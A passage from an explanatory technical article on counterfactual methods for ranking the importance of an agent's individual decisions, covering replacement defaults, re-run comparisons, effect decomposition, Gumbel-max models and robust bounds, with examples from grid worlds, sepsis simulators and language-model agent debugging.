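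Grushin and colleagues saw the problem in an experiment much closer to a ranking. One of their Pong agents sometimes lost a point during a series of random actions and then another after the policy regained control. In some cases, the second loss was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

Whether poor recovery should count depends on the purpose of the ranking. It matters to anyone who wants to prune the policy, because the policy really would fail after the replacement, but it could mislead someone who wants to find the decisive moments of the game itself. Recovery also depends on how the policy was trained. Lan and colleagues trained some agents with an algorithm called SAC and restarted others from states in their own earlier runs. On the two-legged robot, both groups did about equally well in ordinary tests, but after taking over from other SAC agents, the SAC group failed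 38% of the time and the restarted group about 6%. Two policies that look equally good could therefore have their decisions ranked quite differently.

Perfect play is usually impossible to compute, but the analyst can let another well-trained policy finish the replacement runs. If it does much better than the original policy, poor recovery accounts for at least part of the effect. If it does no better, the test is inconclusive, because the second policy may perform poorly when it takes over partway through a run.

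### A suitable default or a neutral one?

The best argument for a default suited to the task is that the agent might plausibly choose it. For a car, Pouget and colleagues suggest "continue driving forwards". Ranking decisions against that default would show which ones did most to cause or prevent a crash. A random turn of the wheel is a less useful comparison. Uniform random replacement makes little sense for agents that act by writing text, because almost every random string is gibberish. An analyst who wants to prune a policy should rank its decisions using the same default that the pruned policy will use.

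However, the analyst's choice of default can determine the result in advance, because any decision that matches the default gets an effect of zero, as the steps beyond the door did with Li and colleagues' navigator. Random replacement doesn't require choosing a default and works in any environment with a fixed list of actions, so it is a sensible choice when no default stands out.

Even so, uniform replacement is neutral only relative to the list of available actions. If a game listed the fatal action in state A under two names, such as "jump" and "jump and fire", the effect would rise from 0.30 to 0.45, although the game would be no more dangerous. In MiniGrid, the agent can try to pick up or drop an object even in an empty corridor, where this does nothing, so a random replacement there often just makes the agent wait for one step.

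When there are only a few actions, the analyst can test each one separately and record its average return instead of choosing one replacement. In state A, the three averages are 0.9, 0.9 and 0. The analyst can calculate every effect in the first table from them and see that the decision matters only because one alternative is fatal. When there are too many actions to test each one, the analyst can at least retest the top-ranked decisions with a second kind of replacement.

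## What happens to the decisions that follow?

Replacing one action usually puts the agent in a state it didn't visit in the recorded episode, and the agent still has to act there. In the re-run procedure, as in McNamee and Chockler's definition, the policy chooses again at every later step. An analyst could instead make the agent repeat its recorded actions, or let the policy choose again while using the same random numbers for both sets of continuations.

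### Choosing again or repeating the recording

When the policy chooses again, the result includes all the consequences of the replacement, even those that come from changes in the agent's later decisions. Statisticians call this the total effect. Repeating the recorded actions gives something closer to a direct effect, which excludes consequences that come through later decisions.

The two methods can give very different effects, as a more detailed map of the lava river shows. Suppose the left door opens west of the bridge and the right door opens east of it. In the recorded episode, the agent went through the left door, walked east to the bridge and crossed. If the analyst forces the right door and lets the policy choose the later moves, the agent walks west to the bridge and reaches the goal as often as before, so the effect of the door is 0. If the analyst repeats the recorded moves instead,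 the agent walks east, away from the bridge, and steps forward into the lava. The right door is now worth 0, so with uniform random replacement the effect is $0.9 - \frac{1}{2}(0.9 + 0) = 0.45$, the same as the effect of crossing the bridge. The effects of the other two decisions don't change, because falling into the lava ends the episode and no decision follows the choice of path.

Many policies recover only some of the time. If the policy gets from the right door to the bridge with probability $p$, the total effect of the door is

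$$0.9 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 + 0.9p) = 0.45(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.5$, the door has an effect of 0.225 and ranks above the choice of path, which has an effect of 0.10. With $p = 0.8$, the door's effect is only 0.09, so it ranks below the choice of path. An early decision seems to matter less when the policy is better at correcting an early mistake.

Recorded actions often make no sense after an earlier decision is replaced. If a support agent looks up a different order, the recorded refund call will still contain the old order number. The recording will also run out if the new episode needs more steps. Replaying recorded actions works better when the steps depend less on each other. *VERSE* (2026), a study of how to improve the software around language-model agents, describes a method that deletes steps from a recorded run and replays the rest. One failed run had 103 steps and failed 14 of the task's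 tests. A version with only 12 of those steps failed the same 14. Two other shortened versions reproduced only 5 of the 14 failures, so the method rejected them. This kind of result shows which steps are enough to produce the failure when the agent can't react to the missing ones. A real agent would react, so the total effect is usually a better basis for ranking a policy's decisions.

### The redrawing problem

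Letting the policy choose again distorts the estimated effect of a decision when the policy's choices are random. In Causal Agent Replay, Shah has the model make one decision again, runs the agent forward many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the outcome of the recorded run. But the agent also makes all its later decisions again, so repeating an early, irrelevant decision gives it a second chance at the later one that caused the failure. The early decision then appears to matter.

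Suppose an agent takes three steps and only the second affects the outcome. The agent makes a mistake at that step half the time, and the mistake always leads to failure. The recorded run failed, so it contains the mistake.

| Step | Failure rate after redrawing it | Drop from the recorded outcome | Failure rate in factual re-runs | Drop from the factual re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
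| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only step 2 has an effect, although steps 1 and 2 look equally important when each redraw is compared with the recorded outcome. A factual re-run of step 1 keeps the original first action and lets the agent choose again at step 2, where it avoids the mistake half the time. Redrawing step 1 gives the same failure rate, so the contrast is 0. A factual re-run of step 2 keeps the mistake and always fails, while redrawing step 2 lowers the failure rate to one half.

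The same thing happens in longer runs. Let $f_k$ be the failure rate when the analyst keeps the first $k$ recorded actions and lets the agent choose the rest. Redrawing step $k$ gives a failure rate of $f_{k-1}$, and a factual re-run of step $k$ gives $f_k$. If the tools always return the same result for the same call, then after all $n$ recorded actions the failure rate is that of the recorded run, so $f_n = 1$. The drop from the recorded outcome is therefore

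$$1 - f_{k-1} = (f_k - f_{k-1}) + (f_{k+1} - f_k) + \dots + (f_n - f_{n-1})$$

The first bracket is the contrast for step $k$. The other brackets are the contrasts for all the later steps, and these should not be credited to step $k$. Much of the redrawing problem therefore comes from the choice of comparison.

Fixing it takes almost no extra work in this setting. A factual re-run of step 1 is the same experiment as redrawing step 2, because both keep the first action and let the agent choose everything after it. An analyst who has redrawn every step only has to subtract neighbouring results. This shortcut works only if the tools behave the same way every time, like the simulated ones in Shah's demonstrations. Otherwise, the analyst has to do the factual re-runs separately.

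### The latest-step rule

Shah noticed the problem and proposed a different solution. For each step, the software estimates a confidence interval for the change from the recorded run, then selects the latest step whose interval excludes zero. Shah calls this the point of commitment, the last step at which a new decision could still rescue the run. In the three-step example, the rule correctly selects step 2, because redrawing step 3 never helps. It also found the decisive middle step in Shah's test on a synthetic three-step model.

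The rule works well when one step decides the outcome, but when several steps contribute, it favours the last one, however small its effect. Suppose an agent first chooses between a good plan and a bad one, each half the time. The good plan fails 10% of the time. With the bad plan, the agent asks for help at the second step 10% of the time. The run always succeeds if it asks and fails if it doesn't. In the recorded run, the agent chose the bad plan and didn't ask for help.

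The failure rate is 0.5 before the first step, 0.9 after the bad plan and 1 after the missed chance to ask for help. The contrasts are therefore 0.4 for the plan and 0.1 for not asking. An engineer would probably want to know about the plan first, but with enough re-runs the rule always selects the second step, not asking for help.

With fewer re-runs, the method usually picks the first step. Shah uses a bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. For 20 to 100 re-runs, an ordinary 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero only if at least four re-runs succeed. Redrawing the second step rescues one run in ten, so the chance of at least four successes is about 13% with 20 re-runs and 99% with 100. Adding re-runs therefore shifts the blame from the larger cause to the smaller one, even though more data normally improves an estimate.

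Chance events after the last decision can also make the rule give a wrong result. Suppose the agent in the lava example took the direct path and failed through bad luck. Its policy is deterministic, so redrawing any decision produces the same action, and 90% of the re-runs succeed. The rule therefore identifies the choice of path as the cause of the failure, even though every contrast with the factual re-runs is 0. A language model that judges the outcomes could cause the same error if it sometimes passed a failed run. Shah prefers fixed rules for judging outcomes because language-model judges add noise.

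The point of commitment is still useful for finding out how late a safeguard could intervene. But the rule returns only one step, and a ranking requires a comparable number for every step. Shah's software can already produce those numbers because it lets the user force an action, including the original one. It also has a separate method, based on Shapley values, for steps that cause a failure together.

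### How often the recorded outcome repeats

The choice of comparison matters most when repeating a run often changes its outcome. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, measured this for systems in which several language-model agents work together. They looked for local errors in recorded runs, restored the system to the moment of each error, and continued both with the original step and with a correction written by a language model. They tested 50 successful and 50 failed runs for each of seven combinations of system and benchmark. The table gives four of the results for failed runs.

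| System and task | Success with the original step | Success with the correction | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 |
| MathChat, olympiad mathematics | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 |

All these runs had originally failed, so a comparison with the recorded outcome would attribute every success in the middle column to the corrections. Corrections would then look slightly more effective in school mathematics than on the exam questions. The factual re-runs show that most of the successful school mathematics runs would probably have succeeded without a correction, and the confidence interval for the remaining 7.3-point difference includes zero.

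Successful runs can be just as hard to repeat. When Huang and colleagues re-ran successful runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose system, without changing anything, only 36.7% succeeded again. If an analyst compared replacement decisions against the recorded success, even a harmless replacement would seem to lower the success rate by more than 60 percentage points, and almost every decision in the run would look vital.

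Other systems fail more consistently, though not always in the same way. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 536 failed runs with the model's temperature at 0, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness. The same failure came back in 68% of the full re-runs, and in 81% when their software first rebuilt part of the recorded history. Trying again up to three times turned only 6.9% of the failed runs into successes, so most of the runs that avoided the original failure must have failed in some other way. Using the recorded outcome here would therefore add little error to a count of successes, but much more to a study of a particular kind of failure.

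The repeat rate also depends on where the re-run starts, and nobody knows it in advance, so Canale and Soulis include factual re-runs in their score. Although every recorded run had failed, agents succeeded in 27.7% of continuations that repeated their own action at a random step. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, also uses factual re-runs in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At the step where the model had been least confident, Zhang replaced its action with whichever of four alternatives had worked best in earlier re-runs. The success rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than in factual re-runs from the same step, with an interval from 0.6 to 20.6.

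Lucky re-runs affect some methods more than others. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) holds a step responsible for a failure if at least one of three proposed corrections leads to success. In the three-step example, where step 1 is irrelevant, each new attempt from step 1 has a one in two chance of success. At least one of three attempts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$, so this test would usually hold step 1 responsible too. The problem doesn't arise in the paper's programming benchmark if re-execution is deterministic, because the unchanged run would fail again. On the other three benchmarks, the software predicts how the corrected run would end. Having it also predict the end of the unchanged run would show how often it predicts success without a correction.

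### Shared random numbers

Factual re-runs remove the false effect of step 1 on average, but each estimate still varies by chance. The true contrast for step 1 is 0, but an estimate from 20 continuations of each kind has a standard error of about 0.16.

Sharing random numbers reduces this noise. The analyst pairs each factual re-run with a replacement run and gives both the same random number at each later step. Suppose the agent makes its mistake at step 2 whenever the number is below 0.5. Then either both runs in a pair make the mistake or neither does, so the difference is exactly 0 in every pair, and one pair is enough to measure it.

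Shah lists this technique, usually called common random numbers, as a way to isolate a step's direct effect. It doesn't do that by itself. If $Y(a,U)$ is the return after action $a$ with random numbers $U$, then

$$E[Y(a,U) - Y(a',U)] = E[Y(a,U)] - E[Y(a',U)]$$

The right-hand side is the total effect, whether or not the two sets of runs share their numbers. In the lava example, an agent that comes through the right door still walks west to the bridge, so the door's effect remains 0. Removing the later actions' part of the effect requires fixing those actions.

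Two runs can easily share random numbers in a simulator that draws one per step, but sharing is much harder with a language model, which draws one for every word or fragment of a word. Once the two runs contain different text, the same number can select different words, and soon they have little in common. Hosted models add variation that the analyst can't control, since even at temperature 0 the result can depend on how many requests the server is handling together. Shah got exact repeats from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

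### Splitting a total effect

An analyst may want to know how much of a decision's total effect passes through later decisions. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides that effect into a part that passes through the later actions of all the agents and a part that passes through the states of the environment. With a single agent, the first part is the effect that passes through the policy's own later decisions.

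Let $a$ be the recorded action and $a'$ the alternative. Write $R(x,y)$ for the expected return in this episode when the environment receives action $x$, but all later actions are the ones the agents would have taken after $y$. In this notation, $R(a,a)$ is the recorded return, and the definitions become:

- Total effect: $R(a',a') - R(a,a)$
- Effect through later actions: $R(a,a') - R(a,a)$
- Effect through states: $R(a',a) - R(a,a)$
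- Reverse effect through states: $R(a,a') - R(a',a')$

Each of these effects is the alternative's return minus the recorded return, so a positive effect means the alternative would have been better. The total effect equals the effect through later actions minus the reverse effect through states, because $R(a,a')$ cancels. It does not generally equal the sum of the second and third effects, as in the example of the two doors. The agent reached the goal in the recorded episode, and the chance events stay as they were in that episode.

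| | Later moves that suit the left door | Later moves that suit the right door |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | 1 | 0 |
| Right door | 0 | 1 |

The total effect of switching to the right door is $1 - 1 = 0$. The effect through later actions and the effect through states are each $0 - 1 = -1$, so adding them gives −2 instead of 0. The reverse effect through states is also −1, and subtracting it from the effect through later actions gives the correct total, $-1 - (-1) = 0$.

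However, this split is hard to interpret because it assigns −1 to the agent's later actions and +1 to the states, even though changing direction saved the agent. The opposite order seems more natural here. Switching doors while keeping the old moves lowers the reward by 1, and letting the agent adapt its moves restores it. In 1992, James Robins and Sander Greenland described two ways to decompose a total effect, as *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis* (2023) explains. The parts add up to the total effect either way, but which part appears to have helped can depend on the decomposition.

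Triantafyllou and colleagues applied their version to simulated patients with sepsis. In each round, an AI system recommends a treatment, which a clinician can override. In one episode where treatment failed, the clinician had accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had instead given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the treatment would have had about an 82% chance of success. Of this 0.82 total effect, about 0.374 passes through the later choices of the clinician and the AI, and about 0.446 through the patient's condition. They suggest that this split matters for blame, since a clinician can be expected to foresee how a drug affects a patient but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond.

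The separate parts can also distinguish decisions that would tie in a ranking. In a second experiment, a language model told two agents which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The recorded run, in which both agents delivered pink objects, earned 183.2. When Triantafyllou and colleagues forced one agent to pick up a green object instead, a sampled run earned 199.0. The deliveries were worth 30 less, but the agents lost 45.8 less to penalties and deductions for movement. The researchers then intervened on the language model instead, making it ask for the green object. The total effect was the same, but all of it now passed through the agent's response, because the language model couldn't change the grid directly.

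These calculations require knowing what the chance events of the recorded episode would have led to after a different action. A simulator that can restart from a past state isn't enough to determine this, and neither is data on states and actions alone. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that a chance event that gives a patient a better result under one treatment never gives a worse result under another. This assumption requires an ordering of the possible results from worse to better. They didn't know the right ordering for the sepsis simulator, so they repeated the experiment with five others chosen at random and reached similar conclusions.

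## Is the effect about this episode or about episodes like it?

Triantafyllou and colleagues estimated how a different treatment would have affected one simulated patient in one episode, with chance factors held fixed. The re-run procedure instead averages over the possible outcomes when an agent in that situation takes a given action.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the difference with a driver. Before braking hard, the driver may wonder whether it will avoid an accident. This is an interventional question, about what an action leads to. After braking, the driver may wonder whether it prevented an accident, which is a counterfactual question about what would have happened on that occasion otherwise. The same decision can rank last under one question and first under the other.

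### A bet on a coin

Suppose a policy always bets on heads before a fair coin toss, and a correct bet earns a reward of 1. Later in the episode, it picks up a prize worth 0.3. In the recorded episode, the coin came up heads, so the return was 1.3. The replacement for each decision is the other available action, which is betting on tails for the first and leaving the prize for the second.

| Decision | Effect with a fresh coin | Effect with the same coin |
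|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Pick up the prize | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If every re-run tosses the coin again, either bet wins half the time, so the bet goes to the bottom of the ranking. It goes to the top if the re-runs keep the original toss, because a bet on tails would have lost.

In the notation of the previous section, $Y(a,U)$ is the return after action $a$ with chance events $U$. If $a$ is the recorded action, $a'$ the replacement and $G$ the recorded return, the two effects are

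$$\text{interventional: } E[Y(a,U)] - E[Y(a',U)]$$

$$\text{counterfactual: } G - E[Y(a',U) \mid \text{recorded episode}]$$

The counterfactual effect needs no factual re-runs, because repeating the original action with the original luck would produce $G$ again. The redrawing problem arose because the analyst mixed the two formulas, subtracting the returns of re-runs with fresh luck from a recorded return that included the original luck.

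An interventional effect is the average of the counterfactual effects over all the ways the episode could have gone from that state. Half of all episodes with this bet are wins, where the counterfactual effect is +1, and half are losses, where it is −1, so the interventional effect is 0. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proves the corresponding result for replacing a whole policy.

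McNamee and Chockler's formula gives an interventional quantity, because it subtracts one expected return from another and does not depend on how chance events turned out in a particular episode. They describe the method as counterfactual reasoning, which is less a mistake than common usage. Oberst and Sontag note that researchers often say "counterfactual" when they want to predict the average effect of an action.

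The two questions have the same answer when the environment and the policy are both deterministic. Each action then leads to exactly one return, so there is no randomness to resample or hold fixed. In a grid world where every move works as intended, McNamee and Chockler's formula gives the effect both for this episode and for episodes like it.

The timing of the chance event also matters. If the coin has already landed under a cup when the agent bets, the saved state includes the side that landed up, and ordinary re-runs give the bet an effect of 1. Similarly, one program for a card game might shuffle the whole deck at the start, while another draws each card at random when a player needs it. The players face the same probabilities in both, but restoring a saved state brings back the same next card only in the first. An analyst should find out which kind of program they are using before interpreting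 the ranking.

### Inferring the luck

To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst needs a structural causal model, which expresses each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term. For a Markov decision process with a deterministic policy, the equations are

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t), \qquad A_t = \pi(S_t)$$

The noise $U_t$ contains all the luck of step $t$. Once its value is known, the next state follows with certainty. Counterfactual inference then takes three steps:

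1. Infer the noise from what happened. The bet on heads won, so the coin landed heads.
2. Intervene on the action. Set the bet to tails and leave the other equations alone.
3. Predict the outcome with the inferred noise. The coin still lands heads, so the bet loses.

A simulator is already a model of this kind, since its code computes the next state from the current state, the action and some random numbers. An analyst who resets the random number generator to its earlier state knows the noise and can skip the first step. This works only if the program still uses each random number for the same purpose. If a replacement action makes the program draw one more number than before, the number that used to determine the coin flip may now determine something else.

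Outside a simulator, the analyst usually sees only part of the noise's effect. If a patient recovers after taking a drug, the analyst learns only that the noise had one of the values that lead to recovery with that drug. If those values would lead to different results with another drug, the analyst can give only a probability for the counterfactual outcome, even though each value gives a definite result.

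### The same probabilities with opposite answers

A complete list of transition probabilities does not determine the counterfactual. For example, the coin bet can be modeled in two ways. The noise can determine which side lands up, or it can determine whether the agent wins, regardless of which side the agent bets on.

| Noise (probability one half each) | Side model: heads bet | Side model: tails bet | Win model: heads bet | Win model: tails bet |
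|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U=0$ | Wins | Loses | Wins | Wins |
| $U=1$ | Loses | Wins | Loses | Loses |

Every column contains one win and one loss, so each bet wins half the time in both models. An experiment that tries bets and counts wins therefore cannot distinguish the two models. After a winning bet on heads, the analyst infers $U=0$ in either model. A bet on tails would then have lost in the side model and won in the win model, so the effect of betting on heads instead of tails is 1 in the side model and 0 in the win model.

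*Counterfactuals Thick and Thin* uses the same pair of models and calls the second one silly. For a real coin it is, because people know that a bet has no influence on how the coin lands. That knowledge is about the mechanism and isn't contained in the probabilities. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a patient's body would have responded to a different drug.

Loewenstein describes a similar case in *Morgenbesser's Coin*. A man called Lucky declines to bet on heads and has no causal contact with the coin, which then lands heads. Most philosophers agree that Lucky would have won if he had bet, usually on the grounds that the bet and the toss are causally independent, but Loewenstein argues that there is good reason to doubt it. Lewis's theory defines causation in terms of counterfactuals, so it is circular if people must know what causes what before they can judge the counterfactual.

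### Gumbel-max and independent noise

Researchers who want a single answer have to choose a model. Oberst and Sontag begin with an example of how a valid model can give a poor answer. An action has four possible outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and outcome 2 occurs. The alternative action would have given probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. One valid model implies that the alternative would have led to outcome 3, although the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Swapping the order of two outcomes in the model changes the answer to outcome 4.

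They propose a condition called counterfactual stability to rule out the first answer. When outcome $i$ occurred, another action could have led to outcome $j$ only if switching to that action multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than the probability of $i$. In the example, the factors are 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so only outcome 4 could have replaced outcome 2.

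Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. Each possible next state $j$ receives a score, and the state with the highest score occurs:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_j \left(\log p_j + g_j\right)$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of state $j$ after the given state and action, and $g_j$ is a random bonus drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. With these bonuses, state $j$ wins with probability exactly $p_j$. To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst draws many sets of bonuses and keeps those for which the observed state wins. The analyst then substitutes the other action's probabilities and checks which state wins with the same bonuses.

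Li and colleagues' attribution method uses independent noise for each combination of state and action. If the altered episode has the same state and action as the recording at a given step, the method keeps the recorded result. Otherwise, it draws a new one.

The choice of path in the lava example shows how much this matters. The direct path succeeds with probability 0.9 and the detour with probability 0.7. The table gives the probability that the detour would have reached the goal, given how the direct path turned out.

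| Model | Direct path succeeded | Direct path failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.78 | 0 |
| Independent noise | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Opposed luck | 0.67 | 1 |

All three models match the known success rates. Gumbel-max would be right if bad weather were the only danger and any storm that would stop an agent on the direct path would also stop it on the detour. Opposed luck would be right if a single guard blocked at most one of the two routes.

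After a failure, the counterfactual effect of taking the direct path is 0 under Gumbel-max, −0.70 under independent noise and −1 under opposed luck. The choice of model therefore determines whether the decision is ranked as irrelevant or as a serious mistake. Averaged over all episodes, however, the effect of the direct path compared with the detour is +0.2 under every model. With independent noise, for instance, the average is $0.9 \times 0.3 - 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.2$.

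Li and colleagues point out that any Markov decision process has a representation with independent noise, so the assumption doesn't restrict the environment, though it does restrict the counterfactuals. The redrawing problem returns whenever replacing an early action leaves the agent in a slightly different state, because the method then draws new noise for the later steps. These errors average out over many episodes, so they do little harm in training, the method's intended use, but they matter more when explaining a single episode.

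Gumbel-max has a weakness too, because its answers depend on how the analyst labels the states. If the next state in the coin game records which side landed up, the coin still lands heads in the counterfactual, so a bet on tails would have lost. If the next state records only "won" or "lost", the result is still "won", so a bet on tails would have won too.

Gumbel-max can also make an outcome more likely after that outcome failed to occur. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives an example in which the agent moved to state 1 but could have moved to state 2 or a third state instead. From a different starting state, it would normally have reached state 2 with probability 0.6, but Gumbel-max raises this to 0.65.

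### When the recorded episode stops mattering

Replacing a single action can put the agent on a path that soon has little in common with the recorded episode. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally et al., 2024) shows that the Gumbel-max counterfactual estimate then becomes an interventional one, without any warning to the analyst.

The recorded step gives information only about the bonuses of states that could have followed it. Suppose the agent could have moved to state A or B and moved to A. The analyst learns that A's bonus was probably high and B's probably low, but learns nothing about the bonuses of C and D. If the altered path reaches a state that only C or D can follow, the counterfactual probabilities equal the ordinary transition probabilities, so the result is an average over episodes rather than specific to this one.

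Kazemi and colleagues therefore say that the recording influences an altered state $s'_t$ and action $a'_t$ at step $t$ if at least one next state is possible both from there and from the recorded pair $(s_t,a_t)$:

$$\operatorname{supp} P(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t) \cap \operatorname{supp} P(\cdot \mid s'_t,a'_t) \neq \varnothing$$

The support, written "supp", is the set of next states with probability above zero. Requiring this at every step can leave almost no alternatives to the recorded path. A looser version, $k$-step influence, requires only that some path of $k$ steps from the altered state includes a point the recording influences. Influence also counts as present when the recording has $k$ or fewer steps left.

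Their algorithm looks for the best alternative to a recorded episode under this constraint:

1. List every state that could have followed one of the recorded steps.
2. Search backwards from those states to find all the states that can reach them within $k$ steps.
3. Build a counterfactual model from these states, plus all transitions near the end of the recording.
4. Remove unreachable states, dead ends and any action that might lead outside the model.
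5. Find the policy with the highest expected return that changes at most $m$ of the recorded actions.

They tried it on a 4×4 grid, where the recorded agent fell into a dangerous square at step 3 of an 11-step path. With $k$ up to 6, no policy did better, because every permitted path led back to the dangerous square. With $k=7$, the agent could reach the goal and earn the highest possible value, but the constraint then excluded little. The model had grown from 15 states to 147, compared with 192 when there is no constraint (each square counts once per time step).

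In a second test, one person in a population of ten was infected, and the recorded policy did nothing for seven steps. Looser constraints allowed better policies. The most effective change was to vaccinate the infected person immediately, which ended the outbreak with a single action, but the algorithm could choose it only with the constraint switched off. Because the constraint keeps an explanation tied to the recorded episode, it can exclude the advice that would be most useful to an official planning for the next outbreak.

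With independent noise, the connection to the recorded episode is lost even sooner, at the first step where the state or action differs, though it can return if the altered path rejoins the recorded one.

### Bounds over all models

Lally and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probability that any compatible model allows, so they don't have to choose a single model. In principle, this means considering every rule that assigns a next state to each combination of state and action. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are $16^{64}$ such rules, or about $10^{77}$. But they prove that the bounds reduce to short formulas that use only the probabilities for the recorded and altered state-action pairs.

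If the two pairs have no possible next state in common, and the recorded transition had probability $q$, then an altered transition with ordinary probability $p$ has a counterfactual probability $\tilde p$ in the range

$$\max\left(0, \frac{p-(1-q)}{q}\right) \le \tilde p \le \min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

To see why, we can picture the noise as a bag of equally likely tickets. A share $q$ of the tickets produces the recorded transition, and a share $p$ would produce the altered one. The two groups can overlap by any amount their sizes allow, and we can't tell from the data how much.

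This changes what lost influence means. When two actions share no next states, Gumbel-max always returns $p$, but $p$ is one value in a range. If each state in the coin game records both the bet and the side that landed up, the two bets have no next state in common. Gumbel-max then gives a bet on tails a one in two chance of winning, even though the coin landed heads. The connection to the recorded episode is lost only in the model, since a real coin would have landed heads under either bet.

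The formula also gives a wider range when the recorded event was less likely. With $p=0.7$, the range runs from 0.67 to 0.78 if the recorded event had probability 0.9, and from 0 to 1 if it had probability 0.1. People mostly ask "what if" after rare accidents, which are the cases where the probabilities narrow the answer least.

When next states do overlap, Lally and colleagues narrow the bounds with two optional assumptions, counterfactual stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, an outcome that occurred can't be less likely under another action than that action ordinarily makes it, and one that was possible but didn't occur can't be more likely. In the earlier example, the bounds ran from 0 to 1 without assumptions, and this narrows them to exactly 0.6. Across five test environments, however, the assumptions narrowed the average range only slightly,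 for instance from 0.65 to 0.55 in the most random one.

They then looked for policies with the best guaranteed return across all compatible models and compared them with policies based on Gumbel-max. The returns below are averages over 100 recorded paths, each under the model least favourable to the policy.

| Environment | Average width of the range | Return of the robust policy | Return of the Gumbel-max policy |
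|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, reliable moves | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid world, unreliable moves | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |

The robust policy was certain to score best in this comparison because it maximises the number in the table. The size of the gap is more informative because it shows how much someone could lose by trusting the wrong model. On a less pessimistic measure, the average over a sample of compatible models, Gumbel-max did better for a simulated sepsis patient whose recorded treatment had ended in catastrophe.

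These bounds assume that the analyst knows the transition probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends them to probabilities estimated from data. In the reliable grid world, a good policy had a true value of 333. With exact probabilities, the average bounds on its counterfactual value were 249 and 387. With estimates from 10,000 recorded paths, they widened to 183 and 398, and with a million paths they narrowed to 241 and 389. More data reduces the error in the probabilities, but not the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the causal model.

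### Debugging and responsibility

An engineer who wants to improve a policy should normally use the interventional effect, because the policy will face the same kind of state again but with different luck. Betting on heads doesn't need correcting after a loss, and the direct path is still the better choice after a failure. A counterfactual ranking of failed episodes would fill the top of the list with good decisions that turned out badly.

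Individual counterfactuals can still help debug a model of the environment. Oberst and Sontag trained a treatment policy on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients and hid their glucose levels and diabetes status. Standard evaluations rated the new policy above the one that had treated the patients, although the new policy was worse. The counterfactual estimate was just as over-optimistic overall, but it also gave a prediction for each patient. According to the model, about 10% of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. A doctor can compare such a prediction with the patient's chart, which contains facts missing from the model, such as glucose levels.

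Judging responsibility for one outcome requires asking the counterfactual question. In medical malpractice, as Oberst and Sontag note, a patient has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach in the standard of care. An average effect can't show this, because even a careless decision may have made no difference to this patient. The interventional effect still helps to show whether the decision was a poor one given what could happen at the time, since a reasonable decision may also have been fatal.

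For this purpose, Lally and colleagues search for the smallest number of changed actions that would have guaranteed a good enough expected return under every compatible model. In one grid-world episode that ended in a fire, changing one action would have kept most of the altered paths out of the fire, but none would have reached the goal. Changing two actions would have brought over 60% of the paths to the goal. The number of decisions that count as responsible therefore depends on the outcome the agent should have achieved. Gumbel-max often underestimated how many changes were needed, which could lead an investigator to blame one decision when correcting it might not have been enough.

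Sometimes an investigator can give only a wide range for a decision's effect in a particular episode. If the agent in the lava example took the direct path and failed, the detour might have been certain to save it or certain to fail as well. Recording more trips along either route would not show which. The investigator would have to find out what stopped the agent and whether it would also have stopped the agent on the detour.

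## What if decisions matter only in combination?

Suppose an agent must pass through a gate to get a reward of 1. On the way to the gate, it passes two levers once each, and its policy pulls both. The replacement action is to walk past the lever. One version of the gate opens if the agent has pulled at least one lever, and the other opens only if it has pulled both.

| Levers pulled | Return if either is enough | Return if both are needed |
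|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If either lever alone opens the gate, replacing one decision doesn't change the reward, so both decisions have an effect of 0 and go to the bottom of the ranking, even though an agent that ignores both levers gets no reward. If the gate needs both levers, each decision has an effect of 1. The effects then add up to 2, although the two decisions together increased the reward by only 1.

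### Sharing the return

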